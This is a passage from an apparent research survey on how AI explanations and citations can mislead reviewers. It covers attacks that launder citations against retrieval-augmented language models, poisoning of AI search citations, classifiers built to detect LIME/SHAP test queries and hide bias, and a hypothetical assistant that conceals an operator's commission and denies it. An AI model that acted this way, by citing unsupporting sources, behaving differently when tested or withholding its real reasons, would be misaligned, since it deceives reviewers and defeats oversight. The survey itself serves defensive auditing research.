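Getting the models to give a wrong answer was much easier than getting them to give the right citation for it. The passage without instructions produced more wrong answers on five of the six models, but the passage with instructions laundered at least as many answers on all six. The main advantage of leaving out the instructions is that a filter looking for them wouldn't detect the passage. A filter for unnatural text wouldn't help much either, because the passages were almost as predictable to a language model as ordinary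 documents.

On HotpotQA, between 0% and 49% of answers were laundered when the passage had no instructions, and on three models the rate was higher than with the instructions. But Guo's measure also counted up to 13% of answers as laundered when there was no attack. Some of these may have been counted because the measure is based on whether the text of the wrong answer appears anywhere in the response. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 19% with the attack and 13% without it, a difference of only 6 percentage points.

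Guo concludes that models that cite more readily are more vulnerable. Qwen2-VL-2B clearly fits this pattern, since it almost never cited anything and so couldn't launder, but the pattern is weak among the other models. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B cited the chosen source in 60% of its answers and Gemma in only 36%, yet Gemma was far more vulnerable.

The order of the documents also mattered. Qwen2.5-VL-3B normally cited the second document about four times as often as the first. When Guo moved the trusted source from first place to second, the instructions laundered 13% of answers instead of 3%. The rates in the table all come from tests with the trusted source second, although Guo assumes that the adversary can't reorder the documents. An adversary would do worse if the trusted source came first. Guo tested no large commercial model, so the rates for the assistants most people use are unknown.

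### Checking which source drove the answer

Guo's defence removes each document in turn and measures how much the answer changes. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question with all the documents.
2. The program removes one document, recalculates the model's probabilities for the answer, and repeats this for every document. The influence of document i is Δ_i = KL(P ‖ P_without i), which is large if removing the document changes the probabilities a lot. The calculation leaves out the citation numbers themselves.
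3. The program subtracts the influence of the cited document from the largest influence of any document.
4. If the gap is above a threshold, the program removes the most influential document and has the model answer again.

Suppose the three documents have influences of 0.1, 0.3 and 4.5, and the model cites the second. The gap is 4.5 − 0.3 = 4.2, which suggests that the answer came mostly from the third document. If the model had cited the third, the gap would be zero.

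Guo sets the threshold so that at most 5% of answers exceed it when there is no attack. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MultiModalQA, the defence caught 10 of the 13 answers laundered with instructions, and laundering fell from 13% to 3%. The false alarm rate was 6% of answers with citations. The defence caught only 6 of the 13 answers laundered without instructions, and laundering fell from 13% to 7%, with a false alarm rate of 15%. About 40% of flagged answers became correct when the model tried again.

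The detection rate is lower because in 7 of the 13 answers laundered without instructions, the cited document was also the most influential one, so there was no gap to detect. The adversary's document had the most influence in only five, so Guo gives a stricter laundering rate of 5% for this attack, counting only those five. The distinction matters little to a reviewer, because in all 13 cases she has a wrong answer and a citation that doesn't support it.

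With three documents, the defence needs four runs of the model instead of one, and with ten it would need eleven. It also needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

A bigger problem is that the defence depends on the model citing faithfully when nobody is attacking it. Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini often didn't. With a threshold high enough to avoid flagging their ordinary answers, the defence caught nothing, and with a threshold of zero the false alarm rate was between 28% and 45%. An adversary who knows about the defence can also write a passage that gives the trusted source more influence on the answer. This raised laundering to 21%, and 12% remained after the defence.

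Guo also asked another language model whether each cited source supported its claim. This check let through only 2 of the 13 answers laundered without instructions, but it also rejected 29 of 49 citations when there was no attack. Many of the false alarms involved sentences such as "this information is from [S2]", which contain no claim to check. Guo argues that such a checker can't solve the problem because it never examines the adversary's document. But a laundered citation by definition doesn't support its claim, so the checker can reject the answer without seeing that document. A more accurate checker might serve reviewers better than tracing influence, provided it didn't give them too many warnings.

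### Rewarding sources that others corroborate

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes removing unreliable documents before the model writes its final answer. A program splits the documents into two groups, summarises each group and breaks each summary into separate claims. It then checks whether each document supports, contradicts or doesn't mention the claims from the other group's summary, so no document can influence the claims it is judged against.

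The program then scores how well a document's verdicts agree with those of the others, beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two careful pages give the same verdict on 9 of 10 claims, but would match on only 5 of 10 if the program compared their verdicts on different claims. Their score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Two pages that contradict every claim match completely whether the program compares the same claims or different ones, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. The program drops documents with low scores and writes a new summary from the rest. Jiang and colleagues argue that this gives website owners, who want to appear in summaries, a reason to report truthfully, and they prove it under certain assumptions.

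In the main tests, most of the documents for each question were reliable, but one presented a plausible falsehood and another contained planted instructions. The share of summaries with the correct answer rose from 25.1% to 72.3% on one set of questions and from 15.6% to 77.1% on another. The cost was about $0.07 per question.

This method doesn't examine citations, but it could stop laundering by removing the adversary's document. However, it needs several documents that cover the same facts, and Guo's questions had only three documents, with the evidence spread between them. The proof also assumes that sources err independently. The program withstood four colluding sources that contradicted every claim, but several sites that published the same detailed lie would corroborate one another. An honest page with newer information than the rest could also be removed.

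### What the reviewer would find

A reviewer who opens the cited page can catch some of these problems.

| What happened | What she finds |
|---|---|
| The model invented the source | A dead link or no such document |
| An adversary laundered the citation | A genuine page on the subject that doesn't support the answer |
| Someone planted a phrase from the answer in another text | The phrase, in a passage about something else |
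| Someone published the false claim | A page that makes the claim |

A reader should be able to detect laundering, but she has to notice that something is missing from the cited page. If the page covers only Derrickson, it confirms that he is American but doesn't mention Wood's nationality. She could easily see that it supports half of the answer and assume that the rest is right. Planted phrases are harder to catch, because a quick search of the page finds the words she is looking for.

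An AI search service can accurately cite a page that makes a false claim. The page exists, supports the claim and is where the service found it, so to catch the error, the reviewer has to judge whether the site is trustworthy. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) made up a concept and posted articles about it on sites where anyone can open an account. Within seven days, 8 of 10 AI search services had cited the articles. The researchers also paid a marketing company $14 to publish posts about another invented topic, and one service cited a post within an hour. False claims about well-covered subjects would probably be harder to get cited, because invented topics have no competing pages.

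### How often people open the source

Most people don't click on the sources cited in AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed browsing by 900 US adults during March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits. This figure covers only the first three links, and the people were searching the web and may not have been trying to check anything.

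People evaluating answers check citations more, but still not often. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants rated their trust in a chatbot's answers and checked a citation for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Hovering over a citation displayed its web address, so some participants may not have opened the page. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students' click rate was highest with ChatGPT, at about 12%.

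Checking sources helps people catch wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of 16 people using ChatGPT, when ChatGPT was wrong and participants checked sources, they reached the right answer in 7 cases and repeated its mistake in 4. One participant accepted a wrong answer about grains of rice on a Go board until they saw from the sources that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. These were ordinary errors, and nobody had chosen the sources to mislead.

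None of the attacks in this section has been tried on reviewers. Guo, Wallat and colleagues, and Khan and Bhuyan measured what models cited, and Liu, Hong and colleagues studied live search services. The studies of people did not include an attacker. People rarely check citations, which suggests that a laundered citation would get a wrong answer past a reviewer.

A tool could make citations easier to check by showing the relevant passage when the reviewer hovers over one. Ouyang and Narechania's students hovered over citations more often than they clicked them. For a laundered citation, the tool would have no supporting passage to show. But if someone had planted a phrase in the source, a short excerpt might show the reviewer that phrase without the cartoon around it.

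## How explanations of classifiers have been made to mislead

Researchers were attacking explanations of *classifiers* before language models explained their own answers. Classifiers are models that sort cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". A lender might use one to decide on loans, and a regulator might want to know whether it treats men and women alike. If the lender keeps the classifier secret, or nobody understands how it works, the regulator may rely on a second program that explains its decisions from the outside.

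The person reading these explanations is usually judging a whole model, so this research is closer to algorithmic audit than to co-audit. But it describes precisely how an explanation can match a model's behaviour and still mislead, and it includes one experiment with people who knew the subject.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP are two widely used programs for explaining classifiers. Both produce a *feature attribution*, which scores how much each feature of a case, such as income or age, contributed to the decision. They work without access to the classifier's internals, by altering the case many times and recording how the decisions change.

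For a refused loan application, LIME works as follows:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the application by adding random noise to the features.
2. It gets the classifier's decision on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a simple formula to the decisions, usually a weighted sum of the features. The weights in this formula are the explanation.

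The program looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier, x′ is an altered copy of the input, π(x′) weights the copy by its closeness to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas. If changing income often changes the decision and changing age doesn't, the formula gives income a large weight and age almost none.

SHAP minimises a sum of the same form, but it alters the case by replacing some of its features with typical values from other cases. Its scores must also add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. If the average applicant scores 0.5 and this one scores 0.2, SHAP might give −0.25 to her loan repayments and −0.05 to her age, which add up to the difference of −0.3.

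### A classifier that recognises the test

Both programs learn mostly from altered copies, and altered copies often don't look like real cases. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this to hide a classifier's bias. Their adversary wants to put an unfair classifier into use. He has to let customers and regulators query it, and they won't approve it if they discover the bias. So he builds a classifier e out of two others:

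e(x) = f(x), if x looks like a real case
e(x) = ψ(x), otherwise

The unfair classifier f decides real cases, and the harmless classifier ψ handles the altered copies that the explanation program submits. The adversary trains a detector on real cases and altered copies to tell them apart.

Suppose a lender's classifier f approves men and refuses women, while a second classifier ψ approves anyone whose repayments would be below 30% of income. A woman applies for a loan with repayments of 35% of her income, and LIME makes four altered copies of her application.

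| Case | Gender (0 = woman, 1 = man) | Children | Repayments | Detector's result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 0 | 2 | 35% | Real | Refuse |
| Copy 1 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 22% | Altered | Approve |
| Copy 2 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 26% | Altered | Approve |
| Copy 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 44% | Altered | Refuse |
| Copy 4 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 38% | Altered | Refuse |

The altered copies of her application that LIME creates are easy to recognise, because no real applicant has 2.4 children or a gender of 0.9. The classifier judges these copies only on repayments, so LIME reports that her repayments were too high. In fact the lender refused her because she is a woman, and a man with the same repayments would have got the loan.

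Slack and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The best known, COMPAS, covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and researchers use it to study predictions of reoffending. The unfair classifier labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The harmless one used one or two invented features unrelated to race as decoys. The second dataset covered crime rates in US communities, and its unfair classifier also used race. The third covered German borrowers. Its unfair classifier used gender, and the decoy was a real feature, loan repayments as a share of income.

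The table shows how often the attack kept race or gender from being the most important feature in the explanation.

| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German borrowers | 91% | 85% | – |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 and the decoy a weight of zero before the attack. Afterward, it gave race zero and the decoy 0.42.

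SHAP was harder to fool, especially when the harmless classifier combined two decoys. Slack and colleagues explain that SHAP's scores have to add up to a fixed total, so when no single feature accounts for the decision, SHAP spreads the total over several, and race sometimes still gets the highest score. The disguise also changed more of the classifier's real decisions. The version built for LIME made the same decision as the unfair classifier on every real case in the test, while the version built for SHAP did so for 91% of COMPAS defendants, 80% of the German borrowers and 75% of the communities.

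The attack depends on the accuracy of its detector, which Slack and colleagues measured by F1 score. The score is 1 when the detector catches every altered copy without false alarms. LIME was very vulnerable once the score passed 0.8. SHAP began to give misleading explanations at around 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid race completely. A classifier disguised for LIME did not work against SHAP, while those disguised for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An adversary therefore does better knowing which program the auditor will use.

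An attentive reader could spot some of these misleading explanations. In the lending example, a woman with repayments of 20% would also be refused, but LIME would count her low repayments in her favour. A refusal should look odd when all the listed reasons favour approval. This should happen often with a random decoy, which would agree with the unfair classifier only about half the time.

### Checking the altered copies

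A disguised classifier treats similar applications inconsistently, and an auditor can look for that. The lender's classifier refuses every real woman but approves altered copies of a woman's application if the repayments are low enough. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes a program that finds the 15 real cases most similar to each altered copy and checks whether the classifier gave them the same decision as the copy. The program does the same for real cases, and a large difference between the results for altered copies and real cases suggests a disguise.

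They tried it on the same three datasets, with three undisguised classifiers and five disguised ones for each explanation program. A higher score means a larger difference between real cases and altered copies.

| Explanation program | Undisguised classifiers | Disguised classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

Any cutoff between 0.00 and 0.12 separates the two groups for SHAP. For LIME, the cutoff has to be between 0.11 and 0.12, which is too narrow a range to rely on because some scores near this boundary varied by about 0.01 when the researchers repeated the test. Carmichael and Scheirer also found the cutoff using the same classifiers they were testing, whereas an auditor would have to choose one in advance.

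Their second program tries to repair the explanation by throwing out suspicious copies and making new ones until enough fit with the real cases. This mostly restored race or gender to the explanations. The exception was LIME on the communities and crime data with one decoy, where race appeared more often in second place but not in first.

For this, the auditor needs a collection of realistic cases, which can be expensive to gather, and has to send the classifier many queries. Sending too many at once could alert the adversary. Carmichael and Scheirer also assume that the adversary always uses the disguise, and they acknowledge that occasional manipulation can be hard to detect. Other researchers have changed LIME or SHAP to produce more realistic copies, which are harder for the adversary's detector to recognise. One version of LIME, called CLIME, needs an expert to write rules about which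 copies make sense.

Combining the two explanation programs may be a simpler defence, since a disguise made for LIME fails against SHAP. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS attack and multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combined explanations stayed above 0.8 accuracy until the adversary's detector reached an F1 score of about 0.75. LIME alone began to fail at about the same point, but more abruptly.

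This was an easier test than a real attack would be, because the researchers used detectors built for LIME or for SHAP, but none built for the combination. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. Multiplying the scores also has an obvious weakness, because if an adversary gets LIME to give race a score of zero, the product is zero whatever score SHAP gives it. This is not a complete attack, since the decoy would still need a nonzero score in both programs to take race's place, but an adversary who knew about the combination could build on it.

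### Explanation maps of the adversary's choice

Some other programs do look inside the classifier. They work out how much its output would change if each input changed very slightly, and show the results as an *explanation map*, for example by marking the pixels that mattered in a photograph. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that an adversary can manipulate several methods of making these maps. For any classifier, there is another that makes exactly the same decisions on realistic data but has explanation maps very close to whatever the adversary chooses.

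The reason is geometric. If you walk along a mountain path and write down your altitude at every step, you can work out how steep the path is, but not how the ground slopes on either side. Your notes would be the same if someone dug away the ground beside the path.

A photograph may have thousands of pixels, but they don't vary independently, and changing them at random almost never produces another realistic photograph. Training and testing use realistic data, so they only constrain how the classifier behaves on such data. An explanation map also measures the slope of the classifier's output in directions that lead away from realistic data, and there are far more of those. An adversary can change those slopes without affecting any decision on realistic data.

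The proof limits how far the maps can be from the adversary's target. If every score lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the data have D inputs but vary in only d independent ways, the average squared error is at most d/D. For images of 784 pixels that varied in only 20 ways, the limit would be 20/784, or about 0.026.

Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a lender that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. To hide the bias, the lender adds the applicant's tax as a third feature. Everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, so 0.4 × income − tax is always zero. The lender can therefore add 1,000 times this amount to the formula without changing any decision. The table shows the effect for a woman with an income of 1 on the lender's scale, where gender is −1 for women and 1 for men.

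| Feature | Value | Original weight | Contribution | New weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Income | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 400.1 | 400.1 |
| Tax | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −400 |
| Total | | | −0.8 | | −0.8 |

The total is the same, but gender now looks unimportant next to the two financial features. A careful reader would notice here that income and tax almost cancel out, but nobody could see that in a map of thousands of pixels.

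The researchers also trained image classifiers to keep their original outputs while producing explanation maps in the shape of the number 42. The similarity between the maps and this target was around 0.8, where 1 means identical, and the classifiers' accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. An adversary needs control over the training to carry out this attack.

The proposed correction keeps only the part of the map that runs along the path. Two classifiers that agree on all realistic data must have the same slopes along the path, so the correction removes the manipulation. In the lending example, the corrected weights are about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, both before and after the manipulation. When Anders and colleagues trained a classifier specifically to manipulate the corrected maps, the manipulation was much less successful than with the ordinary ones.

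This correction requires knowing which directions are realistic. The tax rule makes that easy in the lending example, but for photographs a program has to estimate them. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for a standard set of small colour images, and the researchers say it is difficult and needs a lot of computation for larger collections. If the estimate is inaccurate, an adversary could presumably still manipulate the explanation to some extent.

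Anders and colleagues proved this result only for particular explanation methods, and their own correction resists the attack in theory. The result is sometimes overstated, as when *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes it as a proof that no explanation method of this general type can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones.

### Fairwashing

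*Fairwashing* means presenting an unfair model through explanations that make it look fair. The attacks on LIME, SHAP and explanation maps can all be used for fairwashing, but they require a specially built classifier. An organisation can also keep its unfair classifier unchanged and choose an explanation that makes it look fair.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) studies a common kind of explanation, in which a simple model stands in for a complicated one. A lender might publish a short list of rules that usually gives the same decisions as its secret classifier. The share of cases in which the two agree is called *fidelity*. Many different simple models can have similar fidelity, so the lender can pick the fairest one to publish.

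Suppose half the applicants are men and half are women, and the classifier approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. A simple model that refuses five more of every hundred men and approves five more of every hundred women would cut the gap from 20 percentage points to 10, yet still agree with the classifier on 95% of applicants. High fidelity therefore isn't much protection, because changing a few decisions may be enough to hide half of a large bias.

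Aïvodji and colleagues looked for simple formulas that would explain classifiers but show at most half their unfairness. They used four datasets, several types of classifier and four measures of unfairness. The table shows the fidelity the formulas could keep in every combination. The last column shows the gap between the groups in how often the classifiers gave a positive prediction.

| Prediction | Groups compared | Fidelity, more than | Original gap, percentage points |
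|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Men and women | 92% | 16 to 17 |
| Response to bank marketing | Ages 30 to 60 and others | 96% | 9 to 10 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | African American and Caucasian | 81% | 24 to 28 |
| Credit card default | Men and women | 90% | 2 to 3 |

The credit card result is less alarming than it looks because there was hardly any gap to hide. On COMPAS, where the gap was largest, the formula disagreed with the classifier in nearly a fifth of cases. That might make an auditor suspicious, but simple models often can't match a complicated one closely even without manipulation. Across the tests, requiring the explanation to look fair reduced fidelity only slightly.

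Testing the simple model on new people, or waiting until the lender updated its classifier, did not reliably expose the trick. Fidelity and unfairness were similar for people the researchers hadn't used to build the explanation. A lender could often keep using the same misleading explanation after an update, although for some combinations of classifiers the explanation no longer met the fairness target. In one test on the income data, a formula built for a neural network agreed with it 95% of the time, and with three other types of classifier 93% to 95% of the time.

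Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the risk by finding how fair a simple model can look at a given level of fidelity. If even the fairest one is nearly as unfair as the classifier, there is little room for fairwashing. They found more room in the income data than in COMPAS. Their method measures how much a lender could hide, but doesn't show whether it has hidden anything. An auditor who has the classifier's decisions and knows everyone's gender could also compare men's and women's approval rates directly. People who see only the explanation, such as refused applicants, are the most exposed to fairwashing.

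### Accurate explanations that misled law students

These measurements involved no human readers. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether a high-fidelity explanation can mislead people who know the subject. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 said they had in-depth knowledge of how bail is decided and 31 said they were at least somewhat familiar with it. US judges release defendants on bail if they think the defendants won't flee or commit another crime before trial.

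The researchers first showed the students 37 facts about defendants and asked which ones a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender. The facts they most wanted a model to use were whether a defendant had been in jail before and whether he had missed a court date.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but ignoring previous jail terms and missed court dates. They built it from readable if-then rules so that they could show some students the model itself and find out what they thought of it. A program also produced three explanations, each a different set of if-then rules. The program searched for rules that were easy to read and matched the model's predictions, while leaving out or including particular features as instructed.

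In the main study, 41 students each saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
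| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust. Explanations 2 and 3 both mentioned jail terms and missed court dates, but trust was 10% for the one that included race and gender and 88% for the one that left them out. Each group had only about ten people, but that difference is much too large to be chance. The reasons students gave also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. Adding the features they approved of may have helped a little, since trust rose from 70% to 88%, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

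The explanations could match the model so closely because other facts about a defendant partly reveal race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such an explanation can have perfect fidelity. If a forbidden feature and a permitted one always have the same value, and the model approves everyone for whom the forbidden one is positive, then a rule using the permitted feature gives exactly the same answers. The rule still isn't faithful, because it doesn't report the feature the model uses.

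Knowledge of the subject didn't protect these students from the misleading explanations. Most of those who saw race and gender in the rules rejected the model, but most of those who saw explanations without race and gender trusted it, even though the researchers had told them that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. The researchers knew what to leave out because they had asked the students in advance what they would object to. An adversary could often guess this without a survey. The students weren't practising judges, however, and they had only the explanation to go on.

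Letting people ask questions seemed to help. The remaining six students could ask a program about the model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. With six people, this is no more than a promising sign, and the approach depends on the program answering honestly and the students thinking of the right question.

### What carries over to co-audit

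Most of these attacks require more control than some adversaries of a co-audit tool have. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) groups attacks on explanations into ten common types. Most change the model or the data behind it, and only one changes the explanation alone. The table compares the main attacks with what people around a co-audit tool could do.

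| Attack | What the adversary controls | Who might do this in co-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless behaviour on altered copies | The model | The supplier |
| Explanation maps of his choice | The model's training | The supplier |
| A fair-looking model as a stand-in | The explanation | The operator or the tool's supplier |
| Leaving out what the reader would object to | The explanation | The operator, the tool's supplier, or whoever can rewrite the display |
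| Changing the input to alter the explanation | The input | The author of content the AI reads |

An outside author can't train the assistant or replace its explanation program, so the supplier in an earlier example, who sends an invoice for someone else's assistant to read, could not use the method of Slack and colleagues. He could try to change the explanation through the invoice. This has a precedent in image classifiers, where an invisible change to a picture of a dog drastically changed the explanation map but left the classification as "dog". Such attacks usually need access to the model, although Baniecki and Biecek also mention versions that don't. This doesn't show that the same would work on a language model's prose explanations, and an author who wants to influence those has easier options, such as planted instructions.

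The attack also requires a checking aid that tests the model on altered inputs. ColDeco doesn't do this, because its descriptions come from the code, and neither does a model that writes a paragraph defending its answer. But some checks on language models do. Guo's defence against laundered citations, for example, removes one document at a time and measures how the answer's probabilities change. A dishonest supplier might train a model to detect these tests, perhaps from a gap in the document numbering, and respond to them differently. This is speculation, as Guo's adversary controls only a document. A tool could make the tests harder to detect by renumbering the documents each time, just as more realistic copies make the attack on LIME harder.

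The adversaries also differ in what they hide. A biased lender wants to hide a pattern across many decisions, which no single refusal proves. A co-audit reviewer usually wants to know whether one output is right, and she can often check it without the explanation, for example by adding up the invoice. She is better off than the refused applicant in that respect, provided she does check. But if the output is a recommendation, there may be no correct answer to compare it with, so she depends on the stated reasons much as the law students did.

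The bail study probably applies best to AI assistants, because the manipulation only requires choosing what to mention. Suppose an AI office assistant recommends a cleaning company because the company pays the assistant's operator a commission. The assistant explains that the company charges less than one competitor and can start on Monday. Both statements are true, so a reviewer who checked them would find nothing wrong. She would object to the commission if she knew about it, just as the students objected to the use of race and gender.

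Misleading people this way would be easier with prose than with the explanations in the bail study. Lakkaraju and Bastani needed an algorithm because their explanations had to reproduce the model's predictions without the forbidden features, which was possible only because other features carried much of the same information. Two sentences about price and starting date don't predict what the assistant would recommend in other cases, so no one can measure their fidelity. An operator could get such sentences by instructing the assistant to mention only the benefits to the customer.

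The idea that reviewers would respond as the students did is still an inference. The students read rules about a classifier and decided whether it was fit for use, and their training may have made them especially alert to race and gender. The experiments on prose explanations are consistent with the inference, since people moved towards wrong answers that came with supporting reasons. But those experiments tested one-sided or false arguments, not explanations that left out a true reason.

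The defences for classifiers carry over less well to chatbots. Looking for odd behaviour on altered copies, combining LIME with SHAP and correcting explanation maps all address technical weaknesses that a selective paragraph doesn't have. Asking questions carries over only partly. A reviewer can easily ask a chatbot whether a commission influenced its recommendation, but the reply is more text from the same system, whereas in the bail study a separate program answered by examining the model's behaviour. An operator who told the chatbot not to mention the commission can also tell it to deny that there is one.

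## Whether a false explanation can be detected from outside

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that, under their assumptions, a reviewer can't tell whether a chatbot has given a false reason by examining one decision and one explanation, however closely.

The problem is named after a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of the colour of their skin. This is illegal, so he invents a reason the guest is likely to accept. An online service that decides on loans is in a similar position, because the applicant sends her details and receives a decision and a reason, but can't look inside the classifier.

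### One answer and one reason

The classifier C receives some features that it may use, x_l, and some that it may not, x_d. It is *legitimate* if changing the forbidden features never changes a decision:

C(x_l, x_d) = C(x_l, x_d′) for all values of x_l, x_d and x_d′

The user wants to know whether C is legitimate. Le Merrer and Trédan deliberately make lying difficult for the service. It must always give a reason, and the reason must be a rule that gives the same decision to everyone it covers, such as "we refuse people in white shoes". The user can check that the rule applies to her, that it fits the decision she got, and that it mentions nothing forbidden, but not whether the service applies it to anyone else.

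A dishonest service can pass all of these checks. It makes the real decision with C, then invents a second classifier C′ that uses only permitted features and gives this user the same decision. It explains C′ instead of C. Such a classifier always exists, because the service could use the rule "refuse anyone with exactly your details and admit everyone else".

Suppose a club knows two things about each guest: whether his shoes are white or black, and whether he is over 60. Its real rule is to refuse everyone over 60. A guest over 60 arrives in white shoes, and the bouncer refuses him. Only four possible rules depend on nothing but shoe color.

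| Rule | Decision for white shoes | Fits the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | Admit | No |
| Admit nobody | Refuse | Yes |
| Refuse white shoes | Refuse | Yes |
| Refuse black shoes | Admit | No |

The bouncer says that the club refuses white shoes. An honest club with that rule would have given this guest the same decision and reason, so he can't tell from what he has seen which club he is at. Half of the innocent rules fit what he was told, however many features there are, because every rule has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two fits.

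Le Merrer and Trédan also wrote a program that finds more natural excuses for decision trees, classifiers that ask a series of yes-or-no questions. The program deletes the questions about forbidden features and keeps the branch that the user followed. In the journal version, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) give the example of a club that admits people in disguise only if they are under 60. A 62-year-old in disguise is told that the club doesn't admit disguised people, and a 49-year-old in disguise is told that it does. Le Merrer and Trédan can't guarantee that every excuse will sound sensible, so a user may become suspicious, but she can't prove anything from her own case.

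### Comparing several answers

The 62-year-old and the 49-year-old could expose the club by comparing what they heard. Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs an *incoherent pair* if they have the same permitted features but get different decisions. One such pair proves that a forbidden feature affects the decisions. If a forbidden feature does affect them, at least one pair must exist, because otherwise changing that feature would never change a decision. Trying every possible input would always expose the lie, but a modern classifier has far too many possible inputs for that.

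This test needs only the decisions, but broad reasons can make it easier. Any admitted guest in white shoes contradicts "we refuse people in white shoes", while only an exact double can contradict "we refuse people exactly like you", so a careful liar would give narrow reasons.

To see how hard the pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers, each with 24 features. They treated four features as forbidden. For 50 customers, they replaced these features with another real customer's and recorded how often the network's decision changed.

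| Feature replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs for 99% confidence | Pairs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages. If each pair has a chance p of exposing the classifier, a tester needs enough pairs n for (1 − p)^n to fall to 0.01 for 99% confidence, or 0.001 for 99.9%. Le Merrer and Trédan give the larger numbers as the requirement for 99% confidence, but those numbers match 99.9%. They also seem to have swapped the numbers for employment and age. Reaching 99% confidence therefore takes about a third fewer pairs than they report.

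Even 107 pairs is far too many for someone applying for a loan, though a regulator's program could send them quickly unless the service limited the number of queries or banned the tester. Filling one forbidden feature with a random value exposed the classifier more often, in 8.09% of cases, but it produces unusual customer profiles that the service might recognise as a test.

These were ordinary networks that happened to make some use of the four features. A stronger bias is easier to find. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women with otherwise identical applications, and would approve every successful woman if she were a man. Then 20% of pairs that differ only in gender would expose the bias, and testing 21 pairs would give a 99% chance of finding it. Le Merrer and Trédan also say they can't rule out cleverer ways of searching.

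Customers could pool their results instead of inventing applications, but they would have to tell one another about their savings and jobs. Even then, two applicants who seem identical may differ in some permitted feature that the service knows about and they do not, so different decisions would not prove that the explanation was false.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor who can't choose the cases at all. She gets a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations. Each explanation is a simple rule g that is supposed to match the classifier f within some region R around the case, as LIME's formulas are. She wants to know how often the two disagree there:

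L = Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R]

To estimate this, the auditor needs several sampled cases inside the region. Suppose an explanation holds only for applicants who meet 20 unrelated conditions, and half of all applicants meet each one. The region then covers 1 in 2^20 applicants, or about one in a million, and a sample of 10,000 would probably contain nobody else to compare. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that she needs more data as the regions get smaller. They conclude that for classifiers with many features, the regions are often so small that this kind of audit is practically impossible.

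They also regard passing the audit as necessary but not sufficient, since a rule can match the decisions and still mislead people, as the rules in the bail study did. An auditor who could choose which cases to submit could focus on one region, but a classifier designed to fool LIME or SHAP might detect that those cases are artificial.

### A commitment and a proof

Le Merrer and Trédan suggested that cryptography might help where comparing answers doesn't. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, describe a system that does this for LIME. It uses two standard tools:

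- A *commitment* is a short string computed from secret data, here the numbers that make up the model. The string reveals nothing about the model, and nobody can feasibly find a different model that produces it. It works like a sealed envelope that the lender hands over in advance.
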